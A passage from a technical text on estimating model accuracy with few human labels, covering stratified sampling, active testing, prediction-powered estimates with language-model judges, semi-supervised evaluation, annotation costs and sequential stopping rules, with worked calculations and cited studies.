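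Many language-model tasks require a written answer instead of a class. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that importance-weighted active testing did not beat random sampling on such tasks. They blame the weights, which become large when the surrogate is sure of an answer and the tested model is not. They return to stratified sampling:

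1. A smaller model answers every question ten times.
2. They group the ten answers by meaning and compute the *semantic entropy*, $-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. Ten identical answers give 0, and a split of 7, 2 and 1 gives 0.80.
3. They put questions with zero entropy in one group and divide the rest into four groups of equal size, from low to high entropy.
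4. They allocate labels in proportion to $W_h\left(\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)} + 0.75\right)$, where $s_h$ is the average share of answers that agree with the most common one.
5. They label a random sample in each group and weight the results by group size.

The square root in step 4 lies between 0 and 0.5, so one group's labelling rate can be at most 1.67 times another's. This makes the method fairly safe even if the smaller model is a poor guide.

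With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. The table shows the labels needed for equal precision.

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic questions) | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 27% |
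| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15% |

On MMLU-Redux, Liu and colleagues also compared ways of allocating labels among the same groups. Averaged over five budgets, squared error was 91% of that under random sampling with proportional allocation, 84% with their method, and 83% with the ideal Neyman allocation, which uses the true variances. Even perfect knowledge of the variances would therefore have saved only about a sixth of the labels. At 100 labels, their method had a lower error than the ideal allocation, which must be luck, so differences of a few points mean little here.

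### A low error that hides a bias

Zhu and colleagues studied a method that divides the examples into groups and starts with an estimate of the accuracy in each, based on the model's confidence. It then selects examples to label where the expected reduction in uncertainty is largest, and uses the labels to update the estimates. Unlike Kossen and colleagues' method, it does not correct the result with importance weights.

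In their text-classification test, which used forum posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, the typical error (the *root-mean-square error*) stayed near 3.5 points from 10 labels to 100 while a bias emerged. For a random sample this error equals the standard error, so at the true accuracy of 69.5%, the equivalent number of random labels is

$$n = \frac{0.695 \times 0.305}{0.035^2} \approx 173.$$

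Active testing with 10 labels was therefore as good as random sampling with 173, so it needed about 17 times fewer labels. The next 90 labels barely improved it, and at 100 labels it still only matched 173 random ones. If its error stayed flat, random sampling would overtake it at about 173 labels.

The low error at 10 labels probably comes from the starting guesses. With so few labels, the estimate depends mostly on the model's confidence, much like a label-free estimator, and it was accurate because the confidence happened to be informative. The confidence was less informative on CIFAR-100, where 80 active labels gave an error of 7.4 points, which about 36 random labels would match. Across ten tasks with 80 labels each, active testing had the lower error on seven and random sampling on three.

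Zhu and colleagues propose a *tolerance test* to find such biases. It requires a fully labelled dataset, on which the true accuracy is known and an evaluator can simulate the estimator many times. They use 100 runs. An ordinary significance test asks whether the average estimate differs from the truth at all, which makes it too strict for precise estimators. With 20 labels on 20 Newsgroups, it rejected active testing even though the bias was negligible. The tolerance test asks whether the average estimate lies within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the truth. It uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, and the estimator passes both if

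$$|\text{bias}| + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}} < \varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the number of runs, $s$ the standard deviation of the estimates between runs, and $t$ about 1.66 for 100 runs at the 5% level.

Suppose an estimator has a bias of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 2.5, which together give a root-mean-square error of 3.5. The left side is $2.5 + 1.66 \times 2.5/10 = 2.9$ points, so the estimator fails at a tolerance of 2 points and passes at 3.

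The test hardly limits variance, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a limit on both bias and variance. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{R}$ gives the uncertainty in the *average* estimate over 100 runs, but an evaluator in practice has only one run. Here, estimates from random samples of 20 labels have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If their average over the runs is correct, the left side of the test is only about 1.7 points, so random sampling passes with a tolerance of 2 even though a single estimate is typically off by about 10.

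Their automatic way of choosing the tolerance removes variance from the test. It sets $\varepsilon$ to a margin $\delta$ plus $t\,s/\sqrt{R}$, but the same term appears on the other side and cancels, so the test only checks whether the bias is smaller than $\delta$. On a set of physics questions, the procedure set $\delta$ to 0.78 points because that was enough to tell the two estimators apart, not because anyone needed such a small bias. An evaluator should base the tolerance on the decision at hand and also look at the root-mean-square error. Passing the test on old data does not rule out a bias on a new target, where the model's confidence may be less reliable.

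### When simple random sampling is safer

Proportional allocation is a good default for estimating one model's accuracy, since it rarely does worse than random sampling and often needs a quarter fewer labels. Neyman allocation and active testing are worth considering when labels are very expensive and the evaluator has evidence from the target itself that the model's confidence is informative. A simple random sample is safer in several common situations.

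One case that favours a random sample is when the labels will be used to evaluate several models. Suppose an evaluator samples the hospital's X-rays in proportion to one model's expected loss, then uses the same 100 labels for another model. If that model is also 86% accurate but makes mistakes equally often in both groups, the weighted sample estimates its accuracy only as precisely as 40 random labels would. Active model selection has a similar drawback when new candidates are added later. A random sample works equally well for every later model, and for measures and subgroups that nobody planned for.

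Random sampling is also safer when others will scrutinise the result. A plain count of correct predictions can be reported with a Wilson interval, which works for small samples, while an importance-weighted estimate needs an approximate interval that can miss rare, heavily weighted mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues point out that organisations usually contract out annotation and have it done all at once, which rules out methods that choose each example after seeing the previous label. If the annotators make many mistakes, a method that selects surprising examples will pick up a lot of wrong labels.

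Finally, the savings may not justify the work. If 100 labels cost $5 each, a method that avoids a quarter of them saves $125, which would not pay for many hours of building and checking a surrogate.

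## Combining a few true labels with many cheap predictions

An evaluator who labels 100 X-rays out of 10,000 can still learn something about the other 9,900, for example from the model's confidence or a language model that judges each answer. These automatic ratings can be badly biased, so label-free estimators that rely on them alone can go wrong. A *prediction-powered estimate* averages the ratings over many examples, then corrects that average using the ratings' average error on the labelled examples. It works with an ordinary random sample, so the evaluator can decide to use it after labelling.

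### The estimate

In the earlier example with three levels of confidence, when the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the true accuracy on the target is 59.5%, but the average confidence is 81.2%.

The evaluator labels 100 random inputs and finds that the model is right on 63. The average confidence on those 100 is 83.1%, so confidence overstates accuracy by 20.1 points on the labelled examples. Subtracting this from 81.2%, the average confidence on all the inputs, gives an estimated accuracy of 61.1%. Equivalently, $63 + (81.2 - 83.1) = 61.1$. The correction lowers the sample accuracy by 1.9 points because the sample happened to include slightly too many high-confidence inputs, which made it a little too easy.

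In general, let $Y_i$ be 1 if the model is right on labelled example $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $f_i$ be the cheap rating of that example. With $n$ labelled examples and $N$ unlabelled ones, whose ratings are $\tilde f_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \tilde f_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i\right).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the cheap ratings count. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is the plain share of correct predictions, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the calculation above. As Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*, survey statisticians have long used the same formula under other names.

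For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average, however bad the ratings are. The labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same target distribution, so the two averages in the bracket have the same expected value and their difference is zero on average. If the shift makes every confidence 20 points too high, both averages rise by 20 points and their difference stays the same.

This argument fails if the labelled examples come from the source. The model's average confidence on the source was 86.8% and its accuracy 80%, so the correction would be only 6.8 points and the estimate 74.4%. Difference of confidences (DoC) gives the same estimate, since it amounts to a prediction-powered estimate with source labels in place of target labels.

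### How many labels it saves

With a very large unlabelled pool, the average of the $\tilde f_j$ has almost no random error. The remaining error comes from averaging $n$ values of $Y - \lambda f$, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac1n\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_Y^2 = p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single score, $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the ratings, and the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. This is smallest at $\lambda^* = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma_f^2$. Substituting that value gives

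$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\sigma_Y\,\sigma_f}.$$

Adding predictions to the labels reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the prediction and the true score. The number of labels needed for a given precision falls by the same fraction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) recommends this as a rule of thumb for planning studies. At $\rho = 0.6$, the variance is 64% of what it would be without the predictions, so 100 labels give the same precision as about $100/0.64 = 156$ labels alone.

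| Correlation ρ | Labels saved | Worth of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 119 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 156 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

In the three-level example, the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.43, which saves 18% of the labels. The best weight is 1.33, and it moves the estimate from 61.1% to 60.5%. The weight doesn't have to be exact. The variance at any $\lambda$, relative to using labels alone, is $1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2(\lambda/\lambda^* - 1)^2$. Any weight between zero and twice the best one therefore lowers the variance, and half the best weight achieves three quarters of the maximum reduction.

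A small pool of unlabelled examples reduces the saving to $\rho^2 N/(N+n)$. At 70% accuracy, a margin of ±5 points takes 323 labels without cheap ratings. With ratings that have a correlation of 0.6, it takes 207 labels if the pool is unlimited and 229 if the pool has 1,000 examples. The smaller saving applies when the evaluator is estimating accuracy on future examples. If the evaluator wants the accuracy on a fixed test set and has a rating for every example in it, the variance falls by the full $\rho^2$.

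For a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, the correlation follows from the error rates introduced earlier. If the judge accepts a share $\varepsilon_0$ of wrong answers, rejects a share $\varepsilon_1$ of right ones, and accepts a share $s$ of all answers, then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,(1-\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_1)^2}{s(1-s)}.$$

The seven judges that Zhang and Martinez tested vary widely by this measure. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, single verdicts from the weakest judge would save less than 2% of the labels, and those from the best judge would save about 82%. These judges could compare each answer with a reference answer, which makes judging much easier than solving the problem.

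Confidence scores reduce the number of labels needed in a prediction-powered estimate for much the same reason as in stratified sampling, because both methods correct for a sample that contains too many easy or hard examples. In the hospital example from the previous section, proportional allocation over two levels of confidence needed 73 labels to match 100 random ones, and a prediction-powered estimate from the same two levels also needs 73. An evaluator who uses the same confidence scores for both methods should not expect the savings to add up.

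### What the method saved on machine translation

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six machine-translation datasets with 11 to 17 systems each. People had rated every translation, and 25 to 35 automatic metrics had scored them. The aim was to compare systems, so $Y$ was the difference between the human ratings of two systems' translations of the same text, and $f$ was the difference between the metric's scores. The squared correlation between $Y$ and $f$, averaged over all pairs of systems, is the metric's *saving ratio*, which estimates the share of human ratings that the metric makes unnecessary.

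Averaged over metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 across the six datasets, which saves only 3 to 6% of the ratings. Some metrics did better; MetricX, for example, narrowed the confidence intervals much more than the older BLEU. Gao and colleagues also simulated how many human ratings an evaluator would need to detect the real differences 80% of the time, with and without each metric. The number of ratings saved closely followed the saving ratio, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 across metrics.

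Cheap ratings were more useful for measuring one system than for comparing two. For a single system, their average correlation with human ratings was 0.27 to 0.43, enough to reduce the number of human ratings needed by 7 to 18%. One likely reason for the difference is that metrics partly reflect how hard a text is to translate, which cancels out when both systems translate the same text. Using the same texts for both systems is still better, because separate texts raised the variance of the prediction-powered comparison by 11 to 167%, depending on the dataset.

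The results also show why the human ratings are necessary. When Gao and colleagues used scores from GEMBA alone, a metric that uses a language model, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they combined the same scores with human ratings, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

### Trouble with very few labels

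The best weight $\lambda$ depends on the covariance between the ratings and the true scores, which the evaluator has to estimate from the same small sample. Mani and colleagues calculated how much this adds to the variance of the final estimate. They compared using all the labels both to choose $\lambda$ and to compute the estimate with *cross-fitting*, in which the evaluator splits the labels into two halves, uses each half to choose $\lambda$ for the other, and averages the two results. The table applies their formula for bell-shaped data and an unlimited pool. It gives the variance as a percentage of the variance from labels alone, so values above 100 mean that adding the ratings made the estimate worse.

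| Correlation | 20 labels, reused | 20 labels, cross-fitted | 100 labels, reused | 100 labels, cross-fitted | Best λ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 111 | 101 | 102 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 108 | 97 | 98 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 97 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 71 | 79 | 65 | 67 | 64 |

With $n$ labels, the ratings help only if their correlation with the true scores exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ when the labels are reused, or $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$ with cross-fitting. For 20 labels these thresholds are 0.24 and 0.35, so a typical translation metric would make little difference or do slight harm. For 100 labels they are 0.10 and 0.14.

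Reusing the labels also makes the confidence interval too narrow. The evaluator picks the weight that minimizes the estimated variance in this sample, and the usual formula then treats that weight as if it were fixed in advance. The interval is always narrower than the one from labels alone, even when the ratings are useless. On a protein dataset where the correlation was 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting gave better coverage, and it also removes the small bias that reusing the labels can cause.

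Significance tests have the same problem. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 labels, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so up to 12.3% of the time. A *permutation test* kept the rate close to 5%. It randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times, re-estimates $\lambda$ each time, and checks how often the result is as large as the observed difference. It assumes that the differences are symmetric around their average.

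With 20 to 50 labels, it is often simplest to fix the weight $\lambda$ before labelling, using source data or an earlier target sample. The estimate then stays unbiased, and most of the saving remains even if the shift has made $\lambda$ somewhat wrong. At very high accuracies, the usual interval around a prediction-powered estimate is unreliable, like the Wald interval, and it is better to report the plain count with a Wilson interval.

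### When the judge is no better than the model

Using a language-model judge's uncorrected answers as labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80% right plus another 5%, and model B gets the same 80% right plus another 10%, so B is better. If the judge's answers serve as the labels, a model is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the judge, even when the model is right. A therefore scores 95% and B scores 90%.

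A few true labels can correct this bias, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many labels the judge can save. Their theorem has these conditions:

- the true score of an answer is either right or wrong, and so is the judge's verdict;
- the verdict matches the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right;
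- the evaluator draws the labelled examples at random;
- the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores and verdicts, ignoring the content of the examples.

Under these conditions $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so 100 labels are worth at most 200, however many verdicts the judge provides.

Take a model that is right 90% of the time and a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. The verdicts are correct for $0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 70 = 88\%$ of answers, so the theorem applies. The judge accepts 84% of all answers, and

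$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.09 \times 0.6^2}{0.84 \times 0.16} = 0.24.$$

With this judge, 100 labels are as useful as 132 without it. For the same model, the most useful judge that the theorem allows would reject every wrong answer and 11% of right ones, making 100 labels as useful as 180. The gain reaches the full factor of two only if the model's accuracy is close to 100%.

A better judge can exceed the limit. If it accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, it makes half as many mistakes as the model, and 100 labels are as useful as about 250 would be without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with half as many mistakes as the model can make the labels at most four times as useful.

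The agreement rate alone is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness. A judge that accepts a random 90% of answers agrees with the truth 82% of the time for this model, and its average verdict matches the model's true accuracy. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the true scores, so they don't reduce the number of true labels needed.

With a weight of $\lambda = 1$, a judge that meets the theorem's conditions can never reduce the variance. For the judge with 88% agreement, $\lambda = 1$ raises the variance by 29%, while the best weight of 0.40 lowers it by 24%. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use $\lambda = 1$ and advise using only the expensive ratings when the cheap rating's average squared error exceeds the variance of the true score. This judge exceeds that limit, with an average squared error of 0.12 and a true-score variance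 of 0.09. The limit is stricter if the cheap ratings are not free.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving in true labels for language models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor on MMLU. It then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than its judge, but stayed below two for the model that was better than the judge.

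These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model being tested. The limit therefore matters most when testing a new model that is better than every available judge. It matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a cheaper one.

### Semi-supervised model evaluation

An evaluator can save more labels by making assumptions about the data. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, introduce *semi-supervised model evaluation* (SSME), which uses the scores of several classifiers at once. If several pneumonia detectors score every X-ray, the X-rays of ill patients tend to get one pattern of scores and those of healthy patients another. SSME describes the data as a mixture of such patterns, one for each class. It works as follows:

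1. Run all the classifiers on the labelled and unlabelled examples, and convert their probabilities to a scale without upper or lower limits.
2. Give each unlabelled example a provisional class, drawn at random according to the classifiers' average probabilities.
3. Estimate how common each class is and how the scores are distributed within it, using smooth curves with no fixed shape.
4. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each class for every unlabelled example. Labelled examples keep their true class.
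5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Draw a class for each unlabelled example from its final probabilities, and measure each classifier against these drawn classes and the true labels. Repeat the draws and average the results.

Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, and a certain combination of scores is six times as common among them as among the other patients. The probability that an X-ray with those scores shows pneumonia is $0.2 \times 6/(0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 1) = 60\%$. A detector that flags such an X-ray counts as right in 60% of the draws.

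Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on five yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting hospital admission or recognising toxic comments, with seven to nine classifiers per task and 1,000 unlabelled examples. With 20 labels, SSME reduced the error in estimating performance, averaged over four measures, 5.1-fold compared with using labels alone, while the next best method reduced it 2.4-fold. For accuracy, SSME's reduction was 5.6-fold. The advantage shrank to 3.0-fold with 50 labels and 1.6-fold with 100.

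With 20 labels, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average. At the accuracies in these tasks, a random sample would need roughly 200 labels to do as well. The theorem by Dorner and colleagues does not rule out such a large reduction in labels, because it covers only unbiased estimates and SSME is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

However, the comparison with 20 labels is somewhat unfair to the labelled sample, because the researchers made sure that every sample contained at least one example of each class. In one task, only about 3% of patients returned to the emergency department, and the classifiers, which apparently almost never predicted a return, were 97.7% accurate. A sample of 20 with at least one returning patient would then give an accuracy of at most about 95%, which is always too low. Random samples would often contain no returning patients, and their estimates would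 be right on average.

Like the prediction-powered estimate, SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. A random labelled sample from the target meets this condition, but labelled source data generally would not, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave that case to future work. SSME also needs the fitted mixture to give the right class probabilities, which random sampling cannot guarantee. If the classifiers make the same mistake with high confidence, the mixture may repeat it. Suppose the mixture gives a group of X-rays a 2% chance of pneumonia when 20% of those patients are ill. If the group makes up half the target and a detector calls all of them healthy, the detector's estimated accuracy will be 9 points too high. A prediction-powered estimate with a fixed weight would also start too high, but its correction would remove the 9 points on average.

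Zhang and Martinez found this kind of bias in the usual model for a judge's repeated verdicts, which is a simpler mixture model. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in every setting. SSME does not assume that classifiers make independent mistakes, but it has to learn the joint pattern of all their scores, which gets harder with more classifiers or classes.

An evaluator can combine the two methods to get the benefit of SSME without relying on its assumptions. For example, they can fit the mixture with 20 labels, then use its estimated probabilities that the model is right as the automatic ratings in a prediction-powered estimate. The correction needs a separate random sample of perhaps 50 labels. A good mixture will save many labels because its ratings correlate strongly with the true scores, and the correction will remove the mixture's bias on average even if the mixture is wrong.

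## Setting the labelling budget

The best number of labels depends on what each one costs and how much harm a wrong estimate would do. Published prices range from less than ten cents for a crowd worker's judgment to more than ten dollars for a radiologist's. If the stakes are the same, this difference in price changes that number by a factor of about ten.

### What a label costs

Crowd workers, hired through online platforms, are usually the cheapest human annotators. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), they checked 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at about $0.083 each. *MetaHarm* (2025) puts the cost of labelling 20,000 YouTube videos at $6,000, or $0.30 per video, with three workers judging each one. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd judgments cost £0.41 in total. For very simple items, *CrowdAgent* (2025) cites a platform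 price of $0.015.

Cheap labels can become expensive once the unusable ones are discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100. The crowd looks cheaper per correct answer ($59.82 per 100, compared with $85.13 for the students), but those figures imply that only about 69% of the crowd's answers were correct, and an evaluator cannot tell which ones.

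The price of labels from trained annotators and experts depends mostly on how long each item takes. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) reports paying students €18.30 an hour for two tasks that took 4 and 10 minutes per document, or €1.22 and €3.05 per document. In *MRMR* (2025), annotators who had studied the relevant subject earned $7 an hour and spent 10 minutes on each question, and a validator spent another 4, for a total of about $1.63 per question. *ProMedical* (2026) reports paying experienced physicians $4 per item.

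*FLARE* (2026) estimates that a radiologist needs 22 minutes to label one case, at a cost of 16.28 Canadian dollars (range 12.58 to 19.98). Gathering and preprocessing the case adds 3.75 dollars. These figures are based on a radiologist's rate of 44.61 dollars an hour, only slightly more than the rate listed for a machine-learning engineer. At 200 dollars an hour, the same label would cost 73 dollars.

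Some costs, such as writing guidelines, training annotators and running a pilot, do not depend on the number of labels. In the TikTok study, the test run and pilot cost £72 in wages and the main round cost £162, and the platform's fee added a third to both. Suppose preparation costs $500 and each label costs $5. The first 100 labels cost $1,000, or $10 each, but the next 100 cost $500. The evaluator should use the $5 cost per label to choose the sample size and the total cost, including preparation, to decide whether to label at all.

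Automatic labelling also takes time to set up. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that people need 3 hours to label 100 radiology reports, while writing and refining instructions for a language model takes 6 to 12 hours. The model then labels reports for about $0.02 each. Automatic labelling therefore saves working time only beyond 200 to 400 reports, which is more than many test samples contain.

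### The sample size that minimises total cost

Let a label cost $c$, and suppose an error in the accuracy estimate costs $L$ times its square, so that a 10-point error does four times as much damage as a 5-point one. With $n$ random labels, the average squared error is $p(1-p)/n$, and the expected total cost is

$$cn + \frac{L\,p(1-p)}{n}.$$

One more label adds $c$ to the first term and takes about $Lp(1-p)/n^2$ off the second. More labels are worth buying until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

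$$n = \sqrt{\frac{L\,p(1-p)}{c}}.$$

Suppose a 5-point error costs $5,000. Then $L = 5{,}000/0.05^2 = 2{,}000{,}000$. At 70% accuracy and $5 per label, the best sample size is $\sqrt{2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.21/5} \approx 290$. The cost of the labels and the expected loss from the remaining error are then about $1,450 each, as the two are always equal at the best sample size.

| Price of a label | Best sample size | Standard error (points) | Labels plus expected loss |
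|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2,050 | 1.0 | $410 |
| $1 | 650 | 1.8 | $1,300 |
| $5 | 290 | 2.7 | $2,900 |
| $15 | 170 | 3.5 | $5,000 |
| $50 | 90 | 4.8 | $9,200 |

Few organisations know $L$ precisely, but a rough guess is enough. If the evaluator buys $k$ times the best number of labels, the total cost is $(k + 1/k)/2$ times the minimum, so buying half or twice the best number raises the total cost by only 25%. The best number is proportional to the square root of $L$, so the evaluator would have to misjudge $L$ by a factor of four to be that far off.

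Skipping labelling is sometimes cheaper. In the $5 example, a label-free estimate would cost less than the $2,900 total if its typical error were below 3.8 points, or below 4.4 points if labelling also had a fixed cost of $1,000. Some label-free estimators have had errors this low on average, though not on every target.

The same calculation shows when a second annotator is worth the money. Suppose the model is 70% accurate on a yes-or-no question and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The wrong labels lower the measured accuracy by 2 points, which adds $800 to the cost and brings the total to about $3,750. If two people label each example and a third settles their disagreements, the bias nearly disappears, but each example costs about $10.50 and the total rises to $4,200. With 10% of labels wrong, the second annotator is worth paying for, because the total is $4,600, compared with $6,200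 for single labels.

### Labels for a yes-or-no decision

A squared loss makes sense when the estimate is used to set an adjustable quantity, such as the number of staff who check the model's output. Often the only decision is whether to deploy the model, and then labels are worth buying only if they could change that decision.

Suppose a company gains $10,000 from deploying a model for every point of accuracy above 70% and loses $10,000 for every point below. It expects an accuracy of 75%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, based on a label-free estimate and that estimator's past errors. Without labels, it would deploy the model and gain $50,000 on average, but with a 27% chance that the accuracy is below 70%. If it could learn the true accuracy first and withhold a bad model, it would gain about $13,000 more on average. This amount is the *expected value of perfect information*, which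 is the most that any labelled sample can be worth.

To decide after labelling, the company averages its prior expectation with the sample accuracy, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. With 100 labels, it should withhold the model if 68 or fewer predictions are right. The table shows the average gain from following such a rule.

| Labels | Value for the decision | Cost at $5 each | Value minus cost |
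|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $5,200 | $125 | $5,100 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $500 | $9,400 |
| 250 | $11,600 | $1,250 | $10,300 |
| 400 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

If the company expected 90% accuracy instead, with the same uncertainty of 8 points, even perfect information would be worth only about $160, the price of 32 labels. It could deploy the model without labelling anything first. That conclusion depends on 8 points being a realistic estimate of the uncertainty, and people can easily be overconfident under a distribution shift.

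Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, apply this reasoning to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They measure its usefulness by *net benefit*, the share of patients it flags correctly minus the share it flags wrongly, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the risk above which doctors would treat. If that is 2%, they accept 49 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false alarm counts 1/49 as much as a correct flag.

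When data on 500 patients were already available, further validation had no value at treatment thresholds of 5% and 10%, because no plausible result would have changed the decision to use the model. At 2%, a study of 1,000 more patients was worth 806 additional correctly flagged patients a year across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States. Perfect information was worth 1,004, and increasing the study beyond 4,000 patients added little. These values are rough, since an earlier calculation for the same threshold, in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022), put perfect information at only 400.

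### Stopping early

An evaluator who labels one example at a time could stop as soon as the answer is clear, but ordinary confidence intervals do not account for repeated checking. If the evaluator recomputes a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses the true accuracy is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more checks. Stopping at the first favourable interval raises the chance of reporting one of those misses.

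A *confidence sequence* solves this problem with a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all hold at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for detecting a drop in accuracy uses limits of this kind. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines confidence sequences with a rule that chooses the next question based on how earlier models answered the same benchmark.

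One way to build a valid test is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that accuracy is above 70%:

1. Start with an imaginary $1.
2. Before each label, bet half the money that the model is right, at odds that would be fair if its accuracy were 70%. A correct prediction then multiplies the money by 1.21, and a wrong one halves it.
3. Stop and conclude that accuracy is above 70% when the money reaches $20.

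If the true accuracy is 70%, the average multiplier is $0.7 \times 1.214 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the money does not grow on average. *Ville's inequality* then implies that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks.

If the true accuracy is 85%, the money reaches $20 after about 50 labels on average. A fixed sample would need 80 labels to limit both kinds of mistake to 5%. But if the accuracy is 75%, these bets are too large and the money tends to shrink. With smaller bets, it would reach $20 after roughly 490 labels. Practical methods therefore adjust the bets as labels arrive. The evaluator should also report an interval from a confidence sequence, because the share of correct predictions tends to overestimate accuracy when labelling stops at $20.

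*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method that uses bets to decide whether an update made a language model better, worse or neither, within a set tolerance. SOLD also uses a language-model judge to choose which prompts to label and to correct the estimate. In simulations with sets of 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, it needed an average of 23 to 159 labels per decision when the two versions gave different answers on 15% of the prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when all the answers differed. The hardest cases were improvements only 2 points beyond the tolerance.

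Early stopping also changes which examples are worth labelling. Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance for a fixed budget, rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident. If the judge were wrong on one of those, the prompt's large weight could lose all the money, so every bet has to stay small and evidence builds up slowly. In one hard case, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. Drawing prompts at random and using the judge only to correct the estimate was much safer. It took 1.16 times as many labels as SOLD on average in the main simulations, and 1.36 times as many on MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

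### Mixing cheap and expensive ratings

An evaluator with a cheap judge has to decide how many items to rate cheaply and how many of those should also get an expensive label. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best split for a prediction-powered estimate that gives the cheap ratings full weight. Let $V$ be the variance of the expensive ratings and $M$ the average squared difference between the two kinds of rating. If $T$ items get a cheap rating at price $c_g$ and a random fraction $\pi$ also gets an expensive one at price $c_h$, then

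$$\text{variance} = \frac1T\left(V - M + \frac{M}{\pi}\right), \qquad \text{cost} = T(c_h\pi + c_g).$$

A small $\pi$ lets the evaluator rate more items but makes the correction noisier. The product of variance and cost does not depend on $T$, and it is smallest at

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}.$$

Suppose the cheap rating costs a hundredth as much as the expensive label, $M$ is 0.05 and $V$ is 0.21, its value at 70% accuracy. Then $\pi = \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.05/0.16} = 0.056$, so about 5.6% of items should get the expensive label. The variance is about a third of what expensive labels alone would give for the same money.

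With $1,500, the evaluator could buy 300 expensive labels at $5 each and get a standard error of 2.6 points. Following the rule, the evaluator would buy about 254 expensive labels and spend the remaining $228 on cheap ratings for about 4,550 items, which lowers the standard error to 1.5 points. If only 1,000 items exist, the evaluator can rate all of them cheaply for $50 and buy 290 expensive labels. The standard error for accuracy on future items is then 1.8 points.

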